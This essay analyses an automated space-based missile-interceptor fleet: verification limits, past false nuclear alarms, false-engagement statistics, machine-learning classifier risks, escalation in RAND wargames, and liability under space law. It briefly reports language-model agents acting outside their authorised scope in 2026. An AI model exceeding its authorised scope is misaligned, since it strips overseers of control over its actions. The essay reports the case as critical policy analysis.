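Mathematical proofs can now cover much larger programs than when Parnas wrote. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Engineers could plausibly prove that an interceptor's computer never releases it without a valid command or outside a permitted region. They could not prove that a rising rocket is a weapon, because nobody can define "attack" precisely in terms of heat and motion. Parnas himself objected that a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which may be wrong.

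Computers are now fast enough to run flight software through millions of simulated battles, which should expose many coding errors and overloads that 1980s engineers would have missed. But the simulation itself still has to be validated. Engineers normally do this by comparing a simulation's predictions with real events, and there has been no large nuclear missile attack to compare them with. An enemy would also presumably keep its best countermeasures secret.

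Frequent space launches have weakened Parnas's point about testing the most, at least for false engagements. Countries and companies attempted roughly 330 orbital launches in 2025. Sensors could watch all of them while the interceptors stayed disabled, and engineers could record each time the software would have fired. Even so, it would take years to show that errors were rare. If the software misclassifies one launch in 1,000, the chance that it makes no mistake in $n$ independent launches is

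$$0.999^n.$$

Software that misjudges an average of one launch in 1,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors in 3,000 launches. At 330 launches a year, the software would therefore need about nine years without an error before engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate was below one in 1,000. A major update or a new type of rocket would make some of the earlier evidence less relevant.

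Ordinary launches are also little practice for a massed attack. Latham called a test with one interceptor and one missile "meaningless" for this purpose, and wondered how anyone could test many interceptors against many missiles. Recent wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have given engineers data on real missile salvos, though mostly from shorter-range missiles, whose engines burn for less time than an ICBM's.

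Parnas's point about repair still holds, because engineers can correct a satellite's software between crises but not during a three-minute boost phase. His pessimism now looks too strong for small attacks and for recognising routine launches, but it remains well founded for a large attack by an enemy that has prepared surprises.

### Four false alarms

People have mistaken other things for a nuclear attack several times. On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. The same attack appeared on screens at other command centres. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board. Officers checked data from the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles. None had detected any, and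 the officers ruled out an attack after about six minutes.

On 3 June 1980, American displays showed missiles coming from Soviet submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could have arrived within ten minutes. But the numbers on the displays kept changing without any pattern and differed between command centres, and the sensors had detected nothing. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A cheap computer chip had failed and was changing some of the zeros to twos.

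On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites falsely reported one American missile launch and then four more, after sunlight reflected off high clouds in an unlucky alignment. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had only minutes to tell his superiors what was happening. He doubted the United States would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and had faults. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he hadn't been certain. Ground radars then found no missiles.

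On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. On radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the operators. They tracked the rocket for several minutes before it became clear that it was heading away from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though specialists disagree about how close Russia came to treating the launch as an attack.

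These alarms don't all apply to an interceptor constellation. All four could have contributed to a decision to fire nuclear missiles at another country, but in 1979, 1980 and 1983 there was nothing for an interceptor to hit. An interceptor fired in response would probably have flown through empty space, although in 2003 a Patriot missile chasing a false track hit a real aircraft. A constellation that relied on its own sensors might also have avoided the two American alarms, which arose in the computers that handled the warnings.

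The Norwegian rocket is much more relevant here because the sensors worked and the rocket was real. The operators had not received the message explaining the launch, and they needed several minutes of tracking to settle their doubts. A boost-phase defence would have had to decide well before that. Infrared satellites overhead might have shown the rocket's direction sooner than the Russian radar did, but direction alone doesn't always distinguish a satellite launcher from a weapon. Russia and the United States have both turned retired ICBMs into satellite launchers.

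In each case, people resolved the doubt with information from outside the alarm: another sensor, the rocket's later path or, for Petrov, a judgement about how a war would start. Designers could build some of these checks into software, for example by requiring two independent types of sensor to agree before an interceptor fires. It is harder to list in advance every reason an experienced officer might have to doubt an alarm.

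### How often would a rare error happen?

An error rate that sounds very low can still produce regular mistakes if the software examines enough rockets. Let $L$ be the number of harmless launches a year, $e$ the chance that the software misclassifies one of them as an attack, and $d$ the number of days a year on which the constellation may fire by itself. The expected number of false engagements a year is

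$$L \times e \times \frac{d}{365}.$$

With 330 launches and one misclassification per 1,000, the length of time for which the constellation is armed makes a very large difference:

| Constellation armed | Harmless launches in that time | Average time between false engagements |
|---|---|---|
| All year | 330 | about 3 years |
| Five days a year | about 4.5 | about 220 years |

The error rate is an assumption, since no public test has measured one. The defence could also ignore rockets from known American launch sites, which accounted for more than half of the world's launches in 2025. That would lengthen the three years to about seven. Missile tests and research rockets like the Norwegian one would add launches for the software to judge and shorten that time again.

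Suppose that a real attack comes once a century and the software always detects it. On the same figures, a permanently armed constellation would raise an average of 0.01 true alarms and 0.33 false alarms a year, so only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be true. Firing on an alarm would make sense only if missing an attack were more than about 33 times as bad as a false engagement.

Suppose that half of the risk of attack falls within the five most dangerous days of each year, and that the government arms the constellation only on those days. On average, it would detect 0.005 real attacks a year and raise about 0.0045 false alarms, so roughly half of its alarms would be real. Arming the constellation so briefly makes alarms much rarer and much more likely to be real. But the other half of the attacks would come as a surprise, while the constellation was waiting for a human decision.

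The figure of 220 years also assumes that errors are independent and as rare in a crisis as on an ordinary day, and neither assumption is safe. In a crisis, countries may test missiles, launch replacement satellites at short notice, stop announcing their launches or jam sensors. Engineers may rush out a software change for a newly discovered threat. Each of these could affect many classifications at once, and they are most likely to happen when the constellation is armed.

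If, in 1 per cent of years, a shared fault during the five armed days makes the software misclassify every launch it detects, the average time to a false engagement falls from about 220 years to about 70. The expected number of wrong shots rises elevenfold, because one fault would put all four or five launches at risk. An observer might also mistake several interceptions in a row for evidence that the system was working.

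### What machine learning adds

Parnas's programmers would have written recognition rules by hand. With machine learning, engineers give a program labelled examples, such as infrared recordings of different rockets, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The trained program can pick up patterns that nobody would have thought to write down. But the engineers may find it very difficult to say which patterns it uses, so they have less idea of when it will fail.

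The software may misclassify a launch unlike any of its training examples. A simple classifier has to choose from the categories it was given, and it can assign a high probability to one of them even when none fits. A new company's first rocket could cause this problem, as could a familiar rocket that loses guidance and veers off course. Engineers can add a test for unfamiliar inputs, but then they have to decide what the interceptor does when the test is positive. Holding fire would avoid destroying an unusual satellite launcher, but it would also let through an enemy missile with an unusual engine.

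An enemy could look for ways to fool the software. In the vacuum of space, a light decoy balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and an attacker can put the warhead inside a similar balloon so that the two look alike. Researchers have shown that small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, and a missile designer might be able to do something similar by changing a missile's heat or shape. In the boost phase, an attacker could announce a satellite launch and fire a missile from the same site. A government worried about this would have a reason to treat announced launches with more suspicion, which would put real satellite launches in greater danger.

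There are no data from real ICBM attacks, and the few test flights each year mostly follow planned routes in peacetime, so engineers would have to simulate most of their examples of attacks. If they then tested the classifier in the same simulator, it could score very well by learning the simulator's assumptions, including the wrong ones.

In 1985 Parnas asked whether any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys, because the artificial intelligence of the time copied experts' rules. This objection applies less to machine learning. Engineers who release decoys in their own tests know which object is which, so they can label the data without an expert. But the program would still learn to recognise the engineers' decoys rather than the enemy's. Agents built on large language models are a separate concern because some acted outside their authorised scope in 2026, but no public source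 shows such models controlling interceptors.

A shortage of real attacks can also make the program's confidence score misleading. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless launches, and it detects every attack but mislabels one harmless launch in 1,000. It could then label a new launch an attack and report a probability of about 99.9 per cent, which would be correct if attacks and harmless launches were equally common. With one attack a century and 330 harmless launches a year, the true probability would be the same 3 per cent as before. Engineers can correct the score if they know how common attacks are, but the rate depends on politics and changes from week to week. An operator who saw "99.9 per cent" and had a few seconds to decide would have very little reason to hold fire.

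## If it fires only at missiles, what harm could it do?

An operator with only a few seconds to judge a doubtful alarm might reasonably fire, because a mistaken interception destroys a rocket while a missed warhead could destroy a city. The same reasoning could justify letting the software fire by itself.

### The case for a defensive exception

Most objections to autonomous weapons concern software that decides to kill people. An interceptor carries no explosive and hits an unmanned machine high above the ground, so the enemy loses only the ability to finish an attack. A government that destroyed a foreign rocket by mistake could apologise and pay for it, whereas it could not undo the result of a mistaken nuclear launch. Navies already accept similar reasoning for ships' last-ditch guns, which can fire automatically at incoming missiles at short range.

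Holding fire could do far more harm. The American Physical Society estimates that one nuclear warhead over a major American city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble. *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that hundreds or thousands more people would have died in the recent war in the Middle East without missile defences. Nobody can verify that estimate, but defences in the region have certainly stopped many missiles.

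US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they assess new regulations. At that value, a warhead that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, 20,000 times the loss from mistakenly destroying a rocket and satellite worth $500 million. It would then make sense to fire at anything with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being an attack. In the earlier example of a permanently armed constellation, about 3 per cent of alarms were real, which is 600 times that threshold. If the lost rocket and satellite were the only harm from a mistake, waiting for a person to check would be hard to defend.

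But suppose that a false engagement also had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that destroyed ten cities. The expected loss would then be a tenth of a city, and the defence should fire only if the chance of a real attack were above about 9 per cent. An alarm with a 3 per cent chance of being real would no longer justify firing. If the chance of war were 10 per cent, as it might be in a severe crisis, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. That is close to the share of real alarms in the example where the government armed the constellation on only the five most dangerous days of the year. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the case for a defensive exception depends on what happens after the collision.

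### Destroying a civil or crewed launch

The lack of an explosive makes little difference to whatever the interceptor hits. One design that Barton and colleagues modelled had a kill vehicle, the part that strikes the missile, weighing 136 kg. At a closing speed of 8 km/s, its energy of motion is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 136 \times 8000^2 \approx 4.4 \times 10^9 \text{ joules},$$

about the same as a tonne of TNT.

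Russia launches crews into orbit from Kazakhstan and China launches them from the Gobi Desert, usually three people at a time. Their capsules can pull away from a failing rocket, and in October 2018 an escape system saved both people on a Soyuz that failed about two minutes after launch. A direct hit from an interceptor might leave no time to escape. Crewed launches should be the easiest for software to recognise, because governments announce them in advance and their rockets burn for eight or nine minutes, much longer than an ICBM does.

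Shooting down the launch of a military satellite could cause a more dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose Russia launches a replacement early-warning satellite during a crisis and an American interceptor destroys it. American officials would know that the software had made a mistake, but Russian officials would have to decide whether the United States was trying to blind them before an attack. An American apology would not help them decide, because it would sound the same in either case. No country has ever shot down another's space launch by mistake, so there is no precedent for how a government would react.

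### Warheads that fall short

A correct interception can also hurt people who have no part in the war. A warhead that survives the collision lands short of its target. Barton and colleagues listed this among their main conclusions, and warned that live nuclear, chemical or biological munitions could fall on populated areas in the United States or elsewhere.

A simplified formula gives the greatest distance $D$ that a warhead can travel if the engines stop when it has reached speed $v$:

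$$D = 2R \arcsin\left(\frac{v^2}{2gR - v^2}\right),$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. It ignores the atmosphere, the Earth's rotation and the height the missile has already gained. For a missile on its way from North Korea to Boston, about 11,000 km away, it gives these results:

| Speed when the engines stop | Greatest distance | Where the warhead would land |
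|---|---|---|
| 5 km/s | 3,200 km | Northern Siberia |
| 6 km/s | 5,300 km | Arctic Ocean |
| 7 km/s | 8,900 km | Northern Quebec |
| 7.35 km/s | 11,000 km | Boston |

The warhead would fall on Russia if the missile were intercepted early and on Canada if it were intercepted late. Near the end of the burn, a missile accelerating at 4 g gains about 0.04 km/s every second, so a one-second delay in interception moves the warhead's point of impact by more than 200 km. The interceptor has to hit the missile whenever it can reach it, which leaves very little control over where the warhead lands.

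The warhead might not explode on landing. It might also explode during the collision with the interceptor, either because it wasn't built to survive one or because it was designed to go off when struck. The American Physical Society says such an explosion could blind the defence's sensors while other missiles were still rising. It considers the whole problem less serious than it sounds, because it would arise during a nuclear war and the warhead would probably come down where few people live. That is fair if the alternative is losing Boston, but it may not persuade the Canadian or Russian government. Solving the problem would require reliably destroying the warhead before it separates from the missile, which the Society calls a demanding task.

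If the constellation fires automatically, whoever writes its rules has to accept this risk on other countries' behalf, long before anyone knows where a warhead would fall. Having a human decide during the attack would hardly help, because 30 seconds is too short to consult anyone.

### Debris in orbit

A missile in its boost phase hasn't reached orbital speed, so most of its wreckage falls back to Earth within about half an hour. Some pieces of the interceptor could stay up longer, as could the remains of a satellite launcher hit near the end of its burn. How long they stay depends mainly on altitude, because the thin upper atmosphere slows low objects much more than high ones. Four countries have destroyed their own satellites with missiles, and the results give a rough guide:

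| Test | Altitude | Trackable pieces | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2008 | about 250 km | about 170 | Less than two years |
| India, 2019 | about 280 km | about 130 | Just over three years |
| Russia, 2021 | about 480 km | More than 1,500 | Most fell within a few years |
| China, 2007 | about 860 km | More than 3,000 | Most are still in orbit |

Interceptors would probably orbit a few hundred kilometres up, to stay close to their targets, so their debris would be more like that of the first three tests. A single false engagement is therefore unlikely to pollute space for decades.

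An attack on the constellation itself would be much worse. The American Physical Society assumes a mass of about 600 kg for each interceptor and its support module, roughly a third of the mass of the satellite that Russia destroyed. If an enemy blew up 200 of them and each left 500 trackable pieces, that would add 100,000 pieces, more than twice the number of objects that tracking networks now follow. Most might fall within a few years, but in the meantime they would cross the paths of the International Space Station and China's Tiangong station, which both orbit at around 400 km.

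### Using the interceptors against satellites

An interceptor may be ordered to fire only at missiles, but its hardware could also attack satellites. The American Physical Society calls space-based interceptors "potent anti-satellite weapons" that could reach every satellite, including those in geosynchronous orbit, 36,000 km above the equator. A spacecraft in low orbit has to gain about 2.4 km/s to coast up that far, and the Society's model interceptor can gain 4 km/s. The trip would take about five hours, so the interceptor would need power and a working sensor for that long.

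Satellites are also easier targets than missiles. They follow predictable orbits, so the attacker can choose when to strike and doesn't have to find a dim rocket body beside a bright exhaust within three minutes. The constellation doesn't need an interceptor over every launch site either. One that performed badly against missiles could still be very good at destroying satellites, so a rival could have good reason to fear it even without believing it could stop missiles.

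The Society warns that even a few interceptors "in the guise of a testbed" could threaten other countries' national security satellites and encourage those countries to put weapons in space. Russia and China could track the orbits of the Golden Dome prototypes but could not inspect the software or the orders that limit what the prototypes attack. The Secretary of the Air Force has already said that the United States has other weapons in orbit for use in space.

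### First strikes and attacks on the satellites

A nuclear power deters attack by keeping enough missiles to retaliate after a first strike. Its planners may fear that an enemy will destroy most of those missiles on the ground and then use a missile defence to stop the rest. According to the Atlantic Council, China has 460 ICBMs. If an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, 46 would remain, and a defence able to stop ten would let 36 through. That defence could stop all the surviving missiles only if the first strike destroyed about 98 per cent of the ICBMs. On these figures, which leave out missiles on submarines, the fear looks exaggerated.

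But the surviving missiles might not all launch together. Their crews would have lost communications and commanders, and some would be ready sooner than others. Other satellites would move into the gaps left by used interceptors, so a defence that could stop ten missiles launched at once could stop more if they were launched minutes apart. The constellation could therefore perform better against scattered retaliation than against a planned attack, which makes the fear more reasonable. However, by the American Physical Society's figures, a fleet that could engage ten liquid-fuelled missiles launched together could engage only two or three solid-fuelled ones, and most of China's newer ICBMs use solid fuel.

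Russian planners could check the satellites' orbits to judge whether the system threatens their missiles. According to the Society, interceptors in orbits tilted less than 45° to the equator would threaten China's missiles but not those at Russia's current launch sites. It adds that the United States could easily extend such a system to cover Russia, so the orbits would reassure Russian planners only until the next series of launches.

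A rival that feared the constellation could plan to destroy it early in a crisis. The Society thinks an adversary might attack or sabotage the first interceptors as they reached orbit, to keep the United States from assembling an effective fleet. Once the fleet was in place, an attacker would need to open a gap only over its own launch sites. Other satellites would drift into the gap within minutes, so the attacker would have to launch almost immediately. American commanders who saw satellites disappearing over Siberia would therefore have good reason to expect missiles next, even if Russia had meant only to warn them.

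A nuclear explosion could disable many more satellites at once. In March 2026, US Space Command ran a tabletop exercise in which American and allied officials and contractors worked through the effects of such an explosion, according to Defense One's *A Russian space nuke was focus of US wargame, Space Command says* (2026). The exercise shows that planners take an attack on satellites seriously, but it doesn't show that a missile shield would make such an attack more likely.

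Designers might let interceptors defend themselves and their neighbours. The constellation would then have permission to fire at approaching satellites and anti-satellite missiles, as well as at missiles aimed at the United States. It could fire the first shot if an inspection satellite came too close.

A rival could also automate its retaliation. RAND analysts describe Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to cross the ocean at perhaps 100 km/h and strike the American coast after a first strike on Moscow. Radio works badly under water, so the drone must avoid submarine defences by itself. President Vladimir Putin presented it with other new weapons in March 2018 and described them as an answer to American missile defences. He had an interest in saying so, but the drone does avoid a shield that targets only missiles.

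### The RAND wargame

Some analysts worry about a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on opposing sides react to each other faster than people can stop them, much as trading programs helped drive the US stock market down within minutes in May 2010. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to escalation nobody intended. No such war has happened, so the closest thing to evidence comes from games.

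The best-known wargame is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). It was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and every side had autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead author Yuna Huh Wong explained that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed. The team had also speculated that robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring much.

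The fighting in the game went on to kill people, and Wong said the first deaths changed its character. She concluded that the machines had "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The report found that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

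Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. This complicates General Guetlein's plan to increase automation as a threat speeds up. Washington might announce a switch to automatic fire as a precaution, but Beijing could see it as preparation for war. Keeping the change secret would avoid sending the wrong signal, but then outsiders would not know that an approaching rocket was more likely to be shot down than the day before.

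RAND describes the report, which dealt with conventional conflict, as exploratory. One game can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not how likely it is. The players also knew that nobody would really die, which may have made them bolder.

Later games have dealt with other questions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and compared their choices with those of language models playing the same roles. A later RAND exercise involved a fictional AI in control of robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Breaking Defense reports that participants in a game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused to. No published game seems to cover a crisis with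 an autonomous interceptor constellation in orbit, which is surprising given how much the argument depends on what rivals would do.

### Russian and Chinese objections, and the supporters' reply

Russia and China called the programme "deeply destabilising" in a joint statement on 8 May 2025 and said it could turn space into a "battlefield", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Russia, China slam Trump’s ‘Iron Dome’ missile shield plan* (2025). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reports that they accused Washington of denying the link between offensive and defensive arms. They mean that a country can't safely limit its missiles if its enemy builds an unlimited shield. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* reports that they repeated this in May 2026 and objected to a system for destroying missiles "at all stages of their flight and before they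 are launched".

American sources support part of this complaint. President Trump's order covers attacks from "peer" adversaries, and the Atlantic Council lists among its components a means of "preempting or preventing" an attack before launch. A country that relies on retaliation would fear a force that can strike its missiles on the ground and intercept the survivors. The Pentagon's current plan is narrower. According to the Arms Control Association, Guetlein said in September 2026 that the priority was to stop rogue states and "coercive decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. But the second stage runs to 2035, and Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare for what the United States might have by then.

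The two governments also have reasons to exaggerate. Air University (2025), the US Air Force's education centre, notes that their 2025 statement omitted their own work on space weapons. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* calls Russia's position highly hypocritical because Moscow reportedly plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Their public statements are better evidence of what they want others to believe than of what they would do in a crisis.

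In the 1970s Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade meant to get its warheads past Moscow's small missile defence system, so even a limited defence can lead a nuclear power to improve its weapons. Today's nuclear powers have the same incentive because adding missiles costs far less than defending against them. The American Physical Society estimates that adding one ICBM to an attack costs about $20 million and could force the defender to spend 1,000 times as much. Even if interceptors became ten times cheaper, the attacker would still have a large cost advantage. However, China's rapid missile build-up began before Golden Dome, so the programme can't have caused it.

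Supporters argue that a shield deters attack by making success doubtful. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, quoted by the Atlantic Council, says an attacker facing both a defence and retaliation would have "too few gains and too many losses". The shield would also protect America's ability to retaliate. The deterrence argument, like the fear of a first strike, is a theory about motives. Recent wars in the Middle East are good evidence that defences save lives, but not that they deter attack, since the attackers fired at defended targets anyway.

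The supporters' argument is most convincing for a very small attack. Deaile, in *Missile Defense Reimagined*, accepts that Golden Dome may offer limited protection against rogue states. If an enemy fired one or two missiles to frighten the United States into backing down, or launched one by accident, stopping them could spare the president an immediate decision about nuclear retaliation. But the president would have to trust the shield enough to wait, and may not trust a defence that nobody can test in a real attack.

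## Which state answers for a mistaken shot?

Suppose the United States arms the constellation for five days during a crisis and lets it fire by itself. Country B, which has no part in the crisis, launches a civil rocket carrying a communications satellite. It announced the launch beforehand, but the notice never reached the people who keep the constellation's list of expected launches. The software classifies the rocket as a missile, and an interceptor destroys it. The wreckage falls on a town in Country C and kills ten people.

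Two treaties contain most of the relevant space law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets general rules for what states do in space, and the Liability Convention of 1972 covers compensation for damage caused by space objects. This section assumes that all three countries have joined both.

### Was the interceptor allowed to be in orbit?

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The treaty doesn't define that last term, but lawyers commonly take it to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. A non-nuclear interceptor that destroys a single rocket is none of these. The same article reserves the Moon "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and bans all weapons tests there, so the drafters could have written a broader ban for orbit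 if they had agreed on one.

Some analysts still read the treaty as banning all weapons in space, because it refers repeatedly to peaceful purposes. Kilibarda (2015) partly agrees in *The Militarization of Outer Space and the Liability Convention*. He thinks a missile defence may be lawful as self-defence, but one meant to eliminate other countries' ability to retaliate would conflict with the duty to use space in the interests of all countries. He accepts that the law is ambiguous.

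Governments have mostly acted as though the narrower reading were correct. Many condemned China's 2007 anti-satellite test, but hardly any objected on legal grounds. A British spokesperson said, "We don't believe that this does contravene international law." Country B would therefore do better to object to what the interceptor did than to its presence in orbit.

Article IX might also help Country B. It requires states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests, and to consult before any activity they have reason to believe could cause "potentially harmful interference" with peaceful uses of space. Country B could argue that arming an automatic fleet is such an activity, because the fleet's designers must expect some errors. The United States could answer that it expected the fleet to leave civil rockets alone. Country B could also have requested consultations before its launch, but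 the article sets no penalty for a state that refuses to change its plans.

### When a company caused the error

Article VI makes each state responsible for its "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies, whose activities it must authorise and continually supervise. If a contractor's faulty update caused the misclassification, the United States could not tell Country B to take its complaint to the contractor. Whether the company or an officer should also answer for the shot is a separate question.

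The Woomera Manual does not extend this broad rule on private companies to the use of force or armed attack, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* (2024), which one of the manual's editors co-wrote. If a company rammed a foreign satellite on its own initiative, for example, its government could owe compensation without having attacked anyone. The manual, written by legal scholars and other experts, restates existing law on military space activities in 48 rules. Twenty-four governments commented on a draft, but the manual is not binding.

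This limit would not help the United States in the rocket case. Congress requires the armed forces to own and operate the interceptors, and under ordinary international law a state is responsible for what its armed forces do.

### Who pays for the deaths, and who pays for the rocket?

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage caused by objects it launches, whether on Earth, in the air or in space. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that the article does not expressly require fault or even a wrongful act. The more specific Liability Convention makes the launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so it pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The state pays for damage to another country's space object above the ground only if it, or people for whom it is responsible, were at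 fault.

The ten deaths resulted from a collision between two countries' space objects, so Article IV of the Convention makes both countries liable to Country C without proof of fault. Country C can claim the full compensation from either, which means Country B could have to pay for all ten deaths even though it lost its own rocket.

The United States and Country B would then divide the cost according to their shares of the fault, or equally if nobody can establish the shares. Suppose Country B pays Country C's claim of $20 million. The United States should bear the full amount if Country B can prove that the fault was entirely American, but only $10 million if the evidence stays secret and the shares remain unknown. The equal split therefore gives the United States a financial reason to keep its records closed, though a small one for a government.

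| Loss | Who is liable | Is proof of fault needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in Country C | United States and Country B, each for the whole sum | No |
| An airliner hit by the wreckage | United States and Country B, each for the whole sum | No |
| Country B's rocket and satellite | United States | Yes |
| Another country's satellite, hit by debris from the collision | United States and Country B, each for the whole sum | Yes, by either of them |

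An American ally could be liable too. The Convention counts a country as a launching state if an object is launched from its territory. If a company had launched the interceptor from an allied country, Country C could claim full compensation from that ally, even if the ally had no say in when the fleet fired.

### Is a rising rocket a space object?

Country B's claim for its rocket depends on whether the rocket was a "space object". The Convention doesn't define this fully, but the term covers an object's launch vehicle, and "launching" includes an attempted launch. A rocket carrying a satellite therefore seems to qualify even though it never reached orbit. Pobjie notes in *Outer Space, Military Uses of* that states have never agreed where airspace ends and outer space begins, but this matters little here because the fault rule applies to damage caused "elsewhere than on the surface of the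 earth".

A test missile would be a harder case. Kilibarda thinks a missile fired from one point on Earth to another is not a space object, even if it passes through space on the way. A country that lost one to a mistaken interception might get no compensation under the Convention, though it could still try to claim under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty. A research rocket that goes up and comes straight down, like the Norwegian one of 1995, could raise the same difficulty.

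The interceptor has to be a space object as well. One that has been waiting in orbit clearly is. Kilibarda argues that the Convention must cover weapons, since it would be absurd for states to pay for accidents but not for attacks. He also identifies a gap in which a state could be liable for destroying a satellite with another satellite, but not with a weapon fired from the ground. Golden Dome is supposed to have interceptors both in space and on the ground. If the software had chosen a ground-based interceptor, Country B might have had no claim for its rocket under the Convention.

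### What is fault when software chose the target?

The Convention does not define fault. Kilibarda has no doubt that fault includes deliberate damage, and thinks that it excludes simple collisions and accidents. A mistaken interception resembles both deliberate damage and an accident. The interceptor hit what the software had selected, but nobody meant to destroy a communications satellite.

Country B could argue that breaking a legal duty is itself a fault. It would then have to show only that the shot was unlawful, not how the software reached its answer. The United States would presumably prefer a test of reasonable care. The Convention refers to the fault of a state or of "persons", and software is neither. Under that test, Country B would therefore have to show that people were careless earlier, when they tested the software, set the confidence level required for firing, kept the launch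 list or armed the fleet.

The missing launch notice is fairly good evidence of carelessness. Without that evidence, Country B's claim would be much weaker. Suppose the list was up to date and the software had misclassified only one launch in 1,000 during testing. The United States could present that figure as proof of care. Country B could reply that officials armed the fleet knowing it would sometimes mistake a civil rocket for a missile, and that they imposed this risk on countries the fleet did not protect. The reply seems persuasive, but no tribunal has ruled on such a case.

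Country B's behaviour would matter too. If it had launched without notice from a site it also used for missiles, the United States could argue that Country B had caused part of the confusion and should bear part of the cost.

### Does an honest mistake excuse the shot?

Article III of the Outer Space Treaty applies the United Nations Charter to space. The Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack. Force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. The Woomera Manual concludes that jamming a satellite is unlikely to be a use of force, because no state has claimed that it was in more than 60 years. It records an exception for early-warning satellites. Destroying a rocket is a much clearer case of force.

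If the rocket had really been a missile on its way to the United States, self-defence would be easy to justify. Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act against an expected attack, but nearly all of them should accept shooting down a missile already in flight. According to the Lieber Institute's *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense*, even Yoram Dinstein, who required an attack to be under way, accepted what he called "interceptive self-defence".

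The United States would instead have to argue that it reasonably believed it was under attack. It took a similar position after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, calling the shooting an honest and reasonable mistake, according to RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021). That article, which is mainly about the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in January 2020, rejects the excuse and favours strict liability, because the mere presence of a civil airliner cannot make force necessary.

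CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited research centre, also holds that a mistaken use of force can still be unlawful. It cites the 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice treated necessity as an objective test that left no room for a state's own discretion. But *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* says the general law of state responsibility apparently does not address what follows from such errors. The objective view has better support, but the United States could still argue for the other view.

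Automation makes the excuse harder to use. The captain of the Vincennes believed that an aircraft was about to attack his ship. In the rocket case, nobody had formed any belief about Country B's rocket, because nobody looked at it before the interceptor fired. The United States could say only that it had good reason to trust the software in general. If that were enough, a government could excuse all of a system's future errors in advance by showing that the system had passed its tests. An objective rule avoids this. It would sometimes hold a government responsible even though it had acted on the best evidence available, but the consequence for the state would be compensation rather than criminal punishment.

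The United States would have to pay Country C even if its excuse succeeded. A launching state avoids absolute liability only to the extent that the claimant's gross negligence or intentional act caused the damage, and Country C did nothing to cause it. If the shot broke international law, the Convention removes even that defence. The excuse would matter more against a claim by Country B, because fault is harder to prove if the shot was lawful.

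Country B would also face limits on responding with force. If Washington admitted the error and disarmed the fleet, Country B would have no continuing attack to stop, so an attack on American satellites would be hard to defend as necessary. Its case would be stronger if the fleet stayed armed while Country B had another rocket on the pad. In a comment for Just Security, a legal scholar who values the Woomera Manual thinks that much more remains to be said about the limits on self-defence in space.

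A war between the United States and Country B would change the analysis again. Kilibarda believes that the Liability Convention still applies in wartime because it contains no exception for war, but other lawyers consider this unsettled. The Woomera Manual applies the ordinary targeting rules to space, including the duty to take precautions and the rule of proportionality (Rule 38, according to 2024 slides from ISMLLW, a military law society). Proportionality requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. With an automatic fleet, someone would have to do much of this weighing before knowing where wreckage might fall.

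### What states have paid

The best-known claim under the Convention arose from the accidental fall of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor. It broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill, and Canadian teams searched for the debris until October.

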